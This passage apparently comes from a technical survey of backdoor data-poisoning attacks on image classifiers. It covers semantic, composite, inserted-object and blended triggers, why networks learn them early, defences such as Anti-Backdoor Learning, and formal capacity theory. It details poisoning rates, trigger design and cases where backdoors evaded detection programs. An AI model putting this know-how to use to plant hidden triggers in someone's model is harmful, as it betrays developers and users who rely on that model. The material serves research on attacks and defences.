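| Open Images | No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Backdoor, classes that rarely overlap | 72% | 68% |
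| Open Images | Backdoor, overlap ignored | 58% | 63% |
| ImageNet | No backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, classes that rarely overlap | 70% | 58% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, overlap ignored | 59% | 71% |

Choosing classes that rarely overlap improved clean accuracy by 14 points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet. Its effect on the backdoor is less clear. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded more often when the researchers ignored overlap, although success varied by 8 to 10 points between runs. Results also depended on the trigger. With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, clean accuracy was 77% and attack success was 75%. When the researchers added ten more classes to the jeans dataset, clean accuracy fell to 69% and attack success to 63%, even though they had removed pictures that showed the new classes alongside the poisoned ones.

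Although jeans are common and the advice is to choose a rare object as a natural trigger, the backdoor could work because the researchers controlled the whole training set. They used only clean guitar pictures without jeans, so no picture of a guitarist in jeans had the correct label. An outsider who poisoned part of someone else's dataset couldn't remove the correctly labelled pictures that did show jeans. The finished model would also misclassify guitars whenever somebody in jeans stood nearby, and its owner would soon notice. These datasets are mainly useful for research on defences, which is why Wenger and colleagues made them.

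Some triggers are also less distinct than jeans. One of the most central objects in Open Images was the wheel, and its classes included ambulances, limousines and wheelchairs. All three have wheels, so whether a picture of an ambulance counts as triggered may depend mainly on the camera angle.

### Two ordinary objects as one trigger

A trigger can be rare even when its parts are common. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) used pairs of objects that the model already knew. In one experiment, the model still classified an aeroplane or a car correctly when either appeared alone, but it classified an image containing both as a bird. This avoids most of the conflict between the clean and poisoned parts of the loss, because few ordinary pictures contain both objects. The network also doesn't need to learn to detect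 a new object, because it already responds to aeroplanes and cars. It has to learn a different label for when both responses are strong.

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and usually show a single object, so the researchers made the pairs themselves by joining half of an aeroplane picture to half of a car picture. They first trained a network on 50,000 normal pictures and 5,000 joined ones labelled "bird". The attack success rate was 98.4%, but the network had often learned to associate "bird" with the seam between the two halves instead of the pair of objects. A program that searches networks for hidden triggers recovered a straight line resembling that seam.

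To correct this, they replaced half of the normal pictures with pictures made by joining two halves from the same class, such as two dogs, under the correct label. Seams now occurred in every class and no longer predicted "bird". The attack's success rate fell to 80.8%, which is a better measure of how well the network had learned the combination. Clean accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 82.7% for a network without a backdoor. More generally, a high success rate doesn't show that a network has learned the intended semantic trigger if the poisoned pictures also share some accidental feature.

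Making a composite trigger by joining pictures still involves editing. Lin, Xu and colleagues avoided editing in their attack on object detectors, which find and name several objects in one picture. They collected photographs of people holding umbrellas over their heads and relabelled them so that the detector would report a traffic light. For such triggers, the poisoned photographs made up about 0.7% of the training data.

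They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both the label and the position of each object. On unedited test photographs with the trigger, the detector scored 0.769 for finding the false traffic light. Its score on ordinary pictures hardly changed, at 0.566 against 0.568 without the backdoor. Training on artificially combined pictures gave a slightly lower attack score of 0.727. The researchers also took a few photographs of their own that activated the backdoor. One of their example pictures, which showed people and an umbrella that nobody was holding overhead, did not activate it, so the detector had learned something about how the objects were arranged.

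Lin, Xu and colleagues tried two detection programs in 2020, and neither identified the aeroplane-and-car backdoor. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) repeated the attack and detected the backdoor with a later method, which correctly flagged "bird" as the target class.

### Objects inserted by image editing

Generative image editors can make up for the shortage of suitable photographs. *Versatile Backdoor Attack* describes an automatic process for making visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible (VSSC) triggers. A language model suggests common objects that would look natural beside the classes in a dataset. A generative model then adds the chosen object to each picture, matching its size, position and lighting to the scene. A third model, which can answer questions about images, checks that the object is present and looks natural. If the picture fails this check, the generative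 model edits it again, and the process discards the picture after too many failures.

The result shares features with both kinds of trigger. As with blending, the attacker edits the image file and can make as many poisoned pictures as needed. But the trigger is a recognisable object that looks different in each picture, and the attacker may be able to use a real one at test time. Researchers classify such triggers by different criteria. Abbasi and colleagues count VSSC as a semantic trigger and treat faint blending as a separate line of work. *Versatile Backdoor Attack* describes blended triggers as semantic too, presumably because the pattern can be a meaningful image such as a cartoon. For Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the only criterion is that unedited test inputs can activate the backdoor, so the attacker may add the feature to training pictures artificially.

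VSSC triggers can meet that condition, though less reliably than their results on edited pictures suggest. The researchers used 20,250 photographs of 15 dog breeds and 16,643 photographs of 11 types of food. They inserted a red flower or a harness into the dog pictures, and nuts or a strawberry into the food pictures. They also took 100 new photographs of each real object to test the backdoors. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, with 5% of the training set poisoned unless stated otherwise.

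| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Success, edited pictures | Success, real object | Success, real object, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 89.2% | 95.7% | 65% | 89% |
| Harness (dogs) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 61% | 83% |
| Blended (dogs) | 88.1% | 97.3% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Nuts (food) | 84.3% | 93.9% | 60% | 81% |
| Strawberry (food) | 84.4% | 91.2% | 62% | 83% |
| Blended (food) | 84.5% | 93.5% | not applicable | not applicable |

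The inserted objects did nearly as well as the blended pattern on edited pictures, but success fell by about 30 percentage points when the researchers used real objects. Real flowers and scenes probably differ from the ones the editor produced, and this seems a more likely main cause than the camera. In another test, the researchers printed edited dog pictures and photographed the prints. The red flower still succeeded 97.6% of the time, while the blended trigger fell to 26.2%. Judging by the percentages, this test used only about 42 pictures, but the contrast is large. The network may also have learned to recognise traces of the editing, which a real flower lacks, much as the aeroplane-and-car network learned the seam.

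Herath and colleagues used inserted objects as triggers in federated learning, with two attackers among the eight participants. In a task that sorted celebrities by hair colour, they added black sunglasses to faces and labelled the pictures "black hair". In a traffic-sign task, they added a small blue cap above stop signs and labelled the pictures as a different sign. Each attacker had 300 edited pictures in the face task and 100 in the sign task. The researchers discarded edits with obvious flaws, such as distorted faces.

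They compared their training method with a simpler one, in which the attackers trained on a mixture of clean and edited pictures and did not multiply their updates. When the server averaged the updates in the usual way, even the simpler method had a success rate of 77.2% on hair colour with a ResNet-18 and 91.6% with a VGG-16. Their method reached 81.3% and 91.7%. On the stop signs, with the VGG-16, the simpler method reached 96.6% and theirs 100%. Clean accuracy stayed within about three points of what models trained only by the honest participants achieved, and was sometimes higher.

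The simpler method succeeded here with attackers who made up a quarter of the participants and took part in every round. In the 2018 experiments, a single round of poisoning failed, but poisoning alone succeeded when attackers made up 20% of the participants. The two successes suggest that a semantic backdoor can survive averaging without special scaling if the attackers contribute enough of the training. Herath and colleagues measured success only on edited pictures, not on photographs of people in real sunglasses.

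## How a network learns a blended trigger

A network usually learns a blended trigger in the first few passes through the training data, long before it classifies ordinary images well. This happens because of how gradient descent combines the updates from separate images.

### Why the network learns the pattern early

For each picture in a batch, gradient descent computes a gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter alone rose slightly. It averages these gradients and moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the average. Similar gradients reinforce one another, while conflicting ones partly cancel out.

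The simplified detector, which scores the target class by a weighted sum of pixel values, shows what this does to a blended pattern. Suppose the network currently gives poisoned picture $x'_j$ a probability $p_j$ of belonging to the target class. Training on that picture changes the detector's weights in proportion to

$$(1-p_j)\,x'_j=(1-p_j)\big[\alpha k+(1-\alpha)\,x_j\big]$$

The pattern term $\alpha k$ is the same in every poisoned picture, so 500 poisoned pictures push the weights towards the pattern 500 times. The original image's term, $(1-\alpha)x_j$, varies, showing a dog in one picture and a ship in the next. If pixel values are measured relative to the average picture, these varying terms mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pictures.

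When the poisoned pictures are summed in a weight update, the shared pattern grows in proportion to the number of pictures, while the parts that differ partly cancel and grow only with its square root. With 500 poisoned pictures at a blend ratio of 0.1, the pattern contributes 500 × 0.1 = 50 and the differing parts about 22 × 0.9 = 20, in units of one picture's typical size. The pattern dominates the update even though it makes up only a tenth of each picture. With 20 poisoned pictures at a ratio of 0.02, the pattern contributes 0.4 and the differing parts about 4.4, so the weights mainly pick up accidental features of those 20 pictures.

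Clean pictures do little to stop the network from learning the pattern, because none of them contains it. The factor $(1-p_j)$ is close to 1 at the start, when the network still gets the poisoned pictures wrong. It shrinks towards zero as the detector improves, so the pushes stop once the network fits the poisoned pictures.

An ordinary class such as birds takes longer to learn because its images differ in pose, colour and background. No fixed arrangement of pixels identifies every bird, so the network has to develop detectors for edges, textures and shapes over several layers. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) similarly explains that networks learn simple features first, and that a shortcut learned from a few pictures carries over to the rest if it looks similar in all of them.

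An experiment with a two-part network supports the idea that a very small network can learn a backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch beside a normal image classifier and averaged the two outputs during training. Under each of five attacks on CIFAR-10, the small branch had a higher attack success rate than the main network early in training, but lower clean accuracy. The main network can still learn the backdoor later. When they trained the two parts without extra loss terms to keep them apart, a blended trigger still succeeded 98.5% of the time.

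### How fast the loss falls

In the nine-attack experiment, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, on it. For six of the attacks, including the blended one, the average loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean pictures was still falling steadily.

The loss on poisoned pictures took longer to reach zero for the other three attacks. One of them adds a faint wave pattern to correctly labelled pictures, and the other two target the network's internal features. In general, the early loss fell fastest for the attacks with the highest final success rates.

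Wu and colleagues later varied the strength of a blended attack on a PreAct-ResNet18 network, using the same dataset. The loss on poisoned pictures fell faster at higher poisoning rates and higher blend ratios. The simplified calculation predicts both effects, since more poisoned pictures mean more pushes towards the pattern and a higher ratio makes each push larger.

They also found an exception. The loss on pictures with a small *BadNets* patch fell more slowly than the loss on clean pictures, although the finished backdoor worked well. They suggest that data augmentation causes this. Developers often crop and flip pictures at random during training to add variety, which can move a small patch or cut it off.

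Two other experiments fit this explanation. Li and colleagues measured learning speed without augmentation, and the network learned several triggers, including the patch, within two passes. Turner and colleagues found that augmentation made a patch in one corner almost useless, while one repeated in all four corners worked better with augmentation than without it. A pattern blended across the whole picture is less fragile, because a crop removes only its edges and a flip produces only one mirrored version.

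### Turning early learning into a defence

Li and colleagues found that deleting the pictures with the lowest loss after a few training passes is a poor defence, even if poisoned pictures reach a low loss first. Some poisoned pictures still have a high loss at that point, and after more passes, many easy clean pictures have a low loss too. A strong attack can also survive with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures left in the data.

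Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore widens the gap before using it. For the first 20 passes, it replaces the loss $\ell$ on each picture with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$$

where the threshold γ is 0.5. Above the threshold, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign is negative and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the labelled class, so the network never becomes very sure of most clean pictures. The same rule applies to poisoned pictures, but their loss falls so quickly that it drops well below the threshold anyway.

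The method then sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which is 500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. In a test with the patch trigger, all the pictures it set aside were poisoned, compared with only 26% without the threshold.

The method uses 60 more passes of ordinary training to restore clean accuracy, then 20 passes to unlearn the backdoor. In those last 20 passes, training still lowers the loss on the rest of the data but raises it on the isolated pictures, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. The table shows the results for a trigger of blended random noise.

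| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.5% | 8.6% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 16.2% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 100% | 27.3% | 69.5% | 64.2% |
| Traffic signs | 10% | 100% | 24.6% | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 10% | 99.9% | 21.4% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

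The defence removes most of the blended backdoor but works better on the patch, whose success rate fell to 3.0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on the other two datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that a blended pattern mixes with the background and looks like an artefact that clean pictures can also contain. This would make the pattern harder to isolate and unlearn, even though the network learns it just as early.

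Later tests showed two weaknesses in the method. Wu and colleagues applied it to the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 isolated pictures were poisoned, but at 5% none were, so the method had nothing useful to unlearn. The method can also harm a model when the data contain no poison, because it still isolates 1% of the pictures and unlearns them. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but Zhu and colleagues measured 70.4%, against 91.2% for ordinary training.

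*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes refinements of the approach that separate clean and poisoned data more gradually, so that fewer clean pictures are isolated by mistake. Zhu and colleagues instead discard their small branch after training, which cut the success rate of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 from 98.6% to 0.01%.

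### Forgetting and gradients during training

Average loss shows how quickly a network fits the poisoned pictures, but not how firmly it fits them or whether their gradients agree. Wu and colleagues measured both for blended triggers on CIFAR-10. They varied the poisoning rate with the blend ratio fixed at 0.2, and varied the blend ratio with the poisoning rate fixed at 10%.

A forgetting event occurs when the network gives a training picture its assigned label after one pass through the data but not after the next. For a poisoned picture of a dog with the assigned label "bird", the event is a switch from "bird" to any other label. The forgetting ratio measures how common these events are in a group of pictures.

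The network forgot poisoned pictures less often as the poisoning rate or the blend ratio rose. It forgot them more often than clean pictures when there were few of them or the pattern was faint, and less often than clean ones when the rate and the ratio were both high enough.

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures how well the pictures in a group agree about which way to move a parameter. If $g$ is the gradient for that parameter on one picture, the ratio is

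$$\text{GSNR}=\frac{(\text{mean of } g)^2}{\text{variance of } g}$$

Suppose four pictures give gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Their mean is 1 and their variance is 0.02, so the ratio is 50. If the gradients are −1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −1.0, their magnitudes are the same but they cancel, so the mean and the ratio are both zero.

Averaged over all parameters, the ratio was much higher for poisoned pictures than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and blend ratio, especially early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned pictures sharing one target class, while the clean pictures are spread over ten. The shared pattern probably contributes too, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Researchers could separate them by giving the same pictures the same wrong label without adding the pattern.

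The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It was also much larger for poisoned pictures in every setting. Wu and colleagues explain that the poisoned pictures come from many classes and look very different from one another, so the network needs large changes to put them all in one class.

Some of this may also come from agreement between the pictures' gradients. An earlier version of the study by Wu and colleagues describes the measure as the norm of the average gradient. The average of 100 gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.1 if they point in random directions. A large norm can therefore partly reflect agreement between gradients, not just larger gradients from individual pictures.

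The earlier version also reports that the gradient norm and signal-to-noise ratio for poisoned pictures fell with more poisoned pictures and a stronger trigger, even though the network learns fastest under those conditions. A likely reason is that a strong trigger soon brings the loss close to zero, leaving little gradient to measure. With a weak trigger, the network fits the poisoned pictures poorly, so each one continues to produce a large gradient.

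At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only 50 of the 50,000 pictures carry the trigger. Wu and colleagues found that the poisoned pictures' gradients were still large and well aligned at this rate, but there were too few of them to dominate the network's updates.

### Where blended pictures lie inside the network

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, which the output layer uses to choose a class. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and pictures the network processes alike lie close together. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked these points while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned.

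The blended pictures soon formed a compact cluster apart from the real pictures of the target class. This cluster became small and detached as training went on, and it never merged with the target class. The network therefore gave blended dogs and real birds the same label but represented them differently.

Pictures with a *BadNets* patch also formed a separate cluster, but it later split into smaller groups that seemed to reflect the original objects. The network apparently retained information about whether a patched picture showed a dog or a ship, but lost most of that information for blended pictures. These observations come from two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which can distort distances, so the exact size and separation of the clusters mean little.

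Liu and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the pictures and the last hidden layer, which measures how much the layer's output reveals about which picture went in. They estimated this separately for each group of pictures and added random noise inside the network so that differences smaller than the noise didn't count. For blended pictures, mutual information stayed lower than for clean pictures and was close to zero by the end of training, when the layer's output showed little more than that the pattern was present. For patched pictures, it ended higher than for clean ones.

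The proposed explanation is that blending weakens the original object across the whole picture, whereas a patch leaves most of the object intact. Results were similar on a dataset of house numbers. When only 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the information about blended pictures also fell rapidly to near zero. Another network, VGG16, seemed to rely more on what remained of the original object, so the degree of compression depends partly on the architecture.

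### Did the network memorise the pictures or learn a shortcut?

In papers, "memorising" a trigger may mean either that the network has learned a shortcut or that it has memorised the poisoned pictures themselves. Both would produce a low training loss but different results in other tests.

| Test | If the network learned a shortcut | If it memorised the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Add the pattern to new pictures | It returns the target class | It returns the true class |
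| Make the pattern on new pictures stronger | Success usually rises | Little changes |
| Remove the pattern from the poisoned training pictures | It no longer returns the target class | It still returns the target class |
| Retrain without one poisoned picture, then test on that picture | It returns the target class | It returns the true class |

Tajalli and colleagues measured success rates close to 100% for strong blended triggers on new pictures. Rates this high are possible only if the network learned a general rule.

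Turner and colleagues ran the removal test with a patch and clean-label poisoning. They altered 300 training pictures of cars to make them hard to recognise and added the patch. During training, the loss on these pictures was similar to the loss on clean ones, and often much lower. Without the patch, the loss on the same pictures was high throughout training, which shows that the network was relying on the patch and had not memorised the rest of the picture.

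A more extreme version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. When all 5,000 training pictures of the target class carried the patch, the network misclassified ordinary pictures of that class because it had learned to rely entirely on the patch. Neither test used a blended pattern or false labels, but the removal test would be easy to repeat with them.

The unlearning results also suggest that the network learns one rule shared by the poisoned pictures. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates only 500 of the 5,000 poisoned pictures. When Li and colleagues deleted those 500 and retrained the network from scratch, the patch still succeeded 100% of the time, because 4,500 poisoned pictures remained. Unlearning the same 500, by raising the network's loss on them, cut the patch's success to 3.0%. If the network had stored each picture separately, unlearning 500 of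 them should have had little effect on how it responded to the trigger in other pictures.

The near-zero mutual information for blended pictures also fits this account. A network that recognised each poisoned picture by its own details would need to keep those pictures apart in at least some layers. But Liu and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer, where networks normally bring pictures of the same class together, so this evidence is weaker than the tests on new pictures.

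These findings apply to patterns edited into the pixels. Physical triggers vary much more from one photograph to the next, and some researchers argue that networks learn them differently.

### Faint patterns in few pictures

The evidence for a shortcut is weaker when the pattern is faint and few pictures are poisoned. One reason, from the simplified calculation, is that the pattern's share of the update grows with $\alpha\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of poisoned pictures. When this value is small, the accidental details of the pictures outweigh the pattern, so the network can lower the loss more easily by fitting those details.

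*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses this trade-off in a simple mathematical model with two classes and one artificial neuron. The attacker adds a pattern of strength α to a fraction π of one class and gives those examples the other label. Although α is not a blend ratio, it has a similar role.

If a model can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, the success of the attack depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of training examples poisoned and $\alpha$ is the strength at which the pattern is blended in. Training gives the pattern a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha$. At test time, the pattern's effect on the output is proportional to that weight times $\alpha$, or $\pi\alpha^2$. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples must therefore make the pattern ten times as strong to get the same effect.

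Real networks also learn new features during training. Seddik and Seddik represent this with a detector that responds to the square of the pattern's strength, α. The detector's weight and response both grow with α², so success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the pattern needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Feature learning therefore makes a faint trigger in a few examples easier to learn than the simplified calculation suggests.

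The main experiments used artificial data with the same averages and variation as real image collections. With 1% of one class poisoned and a pattern strength of 1, the attack on data modelled on handwritten digits succeeded 97% of the time if the model could learn the feature, and 15% of the time if it couldn't. A neural network trained on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, also needed a weaker trigger when it could learn features. The theory assumes unlimited training data, which rules out memorising individual examples. It therefore describes a rule that gradually becomes too weak to work, but can't predict when memorisation takes over.

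Turner and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with faint patches. Among 5,000 training pictures of dogs, 75 poisoned ones were too few for the less visible versions of the patch, but 300 were enough. The forgetting results also fit, because a network that keeps forgetting faint or rare poisoned pictures may be treating them much like mislabelled exceptions, which the clean pictures pull back towards their true classes. But it could also have learned the right rule too weakly to apply it every time.

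Testing with a stronger pattern helps distinguish these possibilities, and it often shows that the network has learned a weak rule. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, whenever a faint patch worked on more than 20% of new pictures, the fully visible patch worked on nearly all of them. The network that Lin, Zhao and colleagues trained at a blend ratio of 0.03 hardly responded to the trigger at 0.05 but responded about half the time at 0.3, so it had learned something general about the pattern.

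A network can learn a little even from a feature that appears in only one training picture. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, drew a five-by-five-pixel letter A in the corner of one picture and trained a network on the whole dataset. They then added either the letter or a random patch to other pictures of the same class. In the five clearest cases on CIFAR-10, the letter raised the average probability of that class by 4 to 6 percentage points more than the random patch did. For some pictures the letter had no such effect, and results varied considerably with the random starting point of training.

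Hartley and Tsaftaris call this memorisation because the network could only have learned the feature from one picture. But the effect carries over to other pictures, so it is closer to a very weak shortcut. The feature also only made the network more confident in the correct class, which is much easier than making it classify a dog as a bird. The boundary between a memorised exception and a shortcut therefore seems gradual, and a network may learn a mix of the two.

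To establish that a network had memorised its blended pictures, an experiment would have to show that the network fits them in training but doesn't respond to the pattern at any strength on new pictures. The removal test is less useful for very faint patterns. Removing a 2% blend hardly changes the picture, so the network may return the same label whether it memorised the picture or learned the pattern. Retraining without a chosen picture avoids this problem but requires many training runs, because the variation that Hartley and Tsaftaris found could easily hide the effect of one picture.

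## Two formal accounts of what makes a trigger learnable

Experiments show which triggers particular networks have learned, but not what makes a trigger learnable in general. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when a set of classifiers includes one that follows both the correct rule and a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how much each extra poisoned image strengthens a backdoor.

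### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum consider a task with two classes and a fixed set of possible classifiers, such as all those that separate the classes with a straight line. One classifier in the set is always correct, but the developer doesn't know which. Training returns any classifier in the set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

The attacker picks a change that doesn't alter an input's true class, such as adding a pattern, and uses it for dirty-label poisoning. The attack succeeds if some classifier in the set fits all the clean and poisoned examples and training returns one that assigns nearly all new triggered inputs to the target class.

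Whether such an attack exists depends on the memorisation capacity. Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs and $h^*$ the correct classifier. A set of classifiers can memorise k separate groups of inputs, $X_1$ to $X_k$, if for every way of giving each group a label $b_i$ it contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

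The classifier must give each group its arbitrary label and still classify ordinary inputs correctly. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which this is possible.

Manoj and Blum restrict the capacity to groups that the attacker's allowed changes can produce. They prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least 1 and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny. This fits the face-recognition attack that needed only about 50 poisoned pictures among 600,000.

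*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) describes memorisation capacity as the extent to which a learner can memorise "irrelevant, off-distribution data with arbitrary labels". The name is slightly misleading, because the classifier learns a shortcut that works on new triggered inputs instead of fitting particular training examples.

### A linear example

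Suppose each picture consists of only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Birds have an $x_1$ between 1 and 3, dogs have an $x_1$ between −3 and −1, and $x_2$ is 0 in every clean picture. The correct classifier uses $x_1$ as its score and returns "bird" if the score is above zero.

Since $x_2$ is always 0, a classifier can give it any weight without changing its prediction for any clean picture. The attacker's trigger adds 1 to $x_2$. They apply it to some dogs and label them "bird". A classifier with the score $x_1+6x_2$ then fits both the clean and the poisoned pictures:

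| Picture | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Correct classifier's score | Backdoored classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean dog | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Clean dog | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Dog with trigger | −1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Dog with trigger | −3 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

The clean scores are identical, so no test on clean pictures could distinguish the two classifiers. The weight of 6 follows the general construction in the proof, but any weight above 3 would work. The trigger can also be as faint as the attacker likes. If it adds only 0.1 to $x_2$, a weight of 60 gives the same scores.

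The example also shows why the attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned pictures. If none of the poisoned dogs had an $x_1$ below −2, training might produce a weight of 2.5. A new dog at −3 would then score −0.5 with the trigger, and the classifier would still classify it as a dog.

More generally, if a picture has d numbers but clean pictures vary in only s directions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. In the example, this bound is 2 − 1 = 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so if clean pictures varied in only 100 directions (an invented figure), the capacity would be at least 2,972.

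The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are free. Manoj and Blum prove that a random pattern is very likely to work if d is large enough compared with s and there is a clear gap between the classes. With 100 of 3,072 directions in use, only about 3% of a random pattern's squared length lies in those 100 on average.

A developer who requires a wide gap between the classes can notice the attack, because failing to find a classifier with that gap is a sign that something is wrong with the data. On the clean data, the dividing line can stay at least 1 unit from every picture. After the poisoned dogs are added, the best line comes within 0.24 units of some pictures. Manoj and Blum show that when the trigger is no larger than the original gap, and there is enough poisoned data, no linear classifier can fit that data and keep the gap.

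### When no backdoor is possible

Now suppose that clean pictures fill a square, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ each running from −3 to 3, and that no picture can lie outside it. Dogs are on the left of the line $x_1=0$ and birds are on the right, with no gap between them. Giving $x_2$ a weight of only 0.1 now causes mistakes. A clean dog with $x_1=-0.1$ and $x_2=2$ scores −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the classifier labels it a bird.

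Manoj and Blum prove that linear classifiers have zero capacity whenever clean data fill a convex region in this way. Any line that differs from the correct one misclassifies some clean images, so the attacker can't add a backdoor without reducing clean accuracy.

Flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole space. Suppose inputs are points on a line and the correct label changes twice along it, but the classifier may change its label up to ten times. The eight spare changes let it mislabel four isolated points, using one change to enter each point and another to leave it. Single points have zero probability, so clean accuracy stays the same.

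### Directions in which clean data barely vary

Real pictures probably vary at least slightly in most directions, so whether a direction is unused is a matter of degree. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyse triggers that add the same pattern to every input. They find that if each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a trigger of a given size works best in the direction where clean data vary least.

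The trigger must also be large enough to move inputs away from the clean data. With n training examples, the minimum size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, so going from a thousand examples to a million raises it by only about 41%. If clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds, as in the linear example. Wang and colleagues argue that image data often have such directions, which would explain why invisible triggers can work.

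Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached the same conclusion about direction for linear models trained with a squared loss. They also saw the effect in a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the training set poisoned.

Their theory helps to explain an odd result from the blend-ratio experiments. When Lin, Zhao and colleagues tested a trigger at a ratio of 0.1, training at 0.07 worked better than training at 0.1, and training at 0.2 worked badly. In the linear model, if $a$ is the strength of the trigger in training, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger's direction is approximately

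$$\frac{A\,a}{B+C\,a^2}$$

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. If all three are 1, the weight is 0.4 at a strength of 0.5, rises to 0.5 at a strength of 1, and falls to 0.24 at a strength of 4. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit with a small weight, so the classifier responds less to a weaker trigger at test time.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that noise needed a higher blend ratio than Hello Kitty on all four datasets is harder to explain. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so fine random noise lies mostly in directions where clean pictures vary little, while a cartoon with broad areas of colour doesn't. The theory therefore suggests that noise should be easier to learn than a cartoon of the same overall size. The two patterns may have differed in overall size at the same ratio,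 or convolutional networks may detect broad shapes more easily than a fixed arrangement of unrelated pixels.

### What capacity implies for blended and semantic triggers

Manoj and Blum don't compare blended and semantic triggers, so applying their theorem to these triggers is an inference. Photographs with a cartoon or random noise faintly mixed in almost never occur naturally. Blending therefore moves a picture away from the distribution of natural images, into a region where clean labels place few constraints on the classifier and a flexible network is likely to have spare capacity.

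Purple cars, by contrast, occur in ordinary photographs. The proof that zero capacity rules out an attack covers this case. If triggered inputs have any chance of occurring in ordinary data, a backdoor that works on them must cause errors there. Suppose one ordinary picture in 1,000 shows a purple car, and the backdoor makes the network classify 95% of these pictures as birds. Clean accuracy then falls by 0.095 percentage points. Under the theorem, this is a failed attack, although a real attacker would accept such a small loss.

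Even if the clean data contain no purple cars, they contain many red and blue ones labelled "car". To learn a backdoor triggered by purple cars, the network has to classify them differently from these very similar pictures, which is probably harder than learning a backdoor triggered by a pattern unlike anything in the data.

On this view, a trigger's distance from the clean data matters more than whether it is an object or a pattern. An unusual hat that only the attacker owns may leave almost as much spare capacity as random noise. Researchers can also create spare capacity for a common object by removing correctly labelled examples, as Wenger and colleagues did with jeans.

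The theorem establishes whether a suitable classifier exists, but not whether gradient descent will find it. Manoj and Blum also caution that their statistical assumptions don't automatically hold for deep networks. Large networks can fit almost any labels, so they probably have the capacity to fit most semantic triggers too. Capacity alone therefore can't explain why some triggers need many more poisoned images than others.

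### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues study how a model's predictions change as more of its training pictures have a given feature. They define a feature as any yes-or-no function of a picture, such as "contains a red square" or "shows cat ears". The support of a feature is the set of training pictures that have it. A backdoor trigger is a feature in this sense, and its support includes all the poisoned pictures.

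The output function g(k) is the average output on pictures with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other pictures with it. The output is a margin: the network's raw score for the picture's assigned label minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means that the network returns the assigned label. The strength of the feature at k is the change in the margin from one more example:

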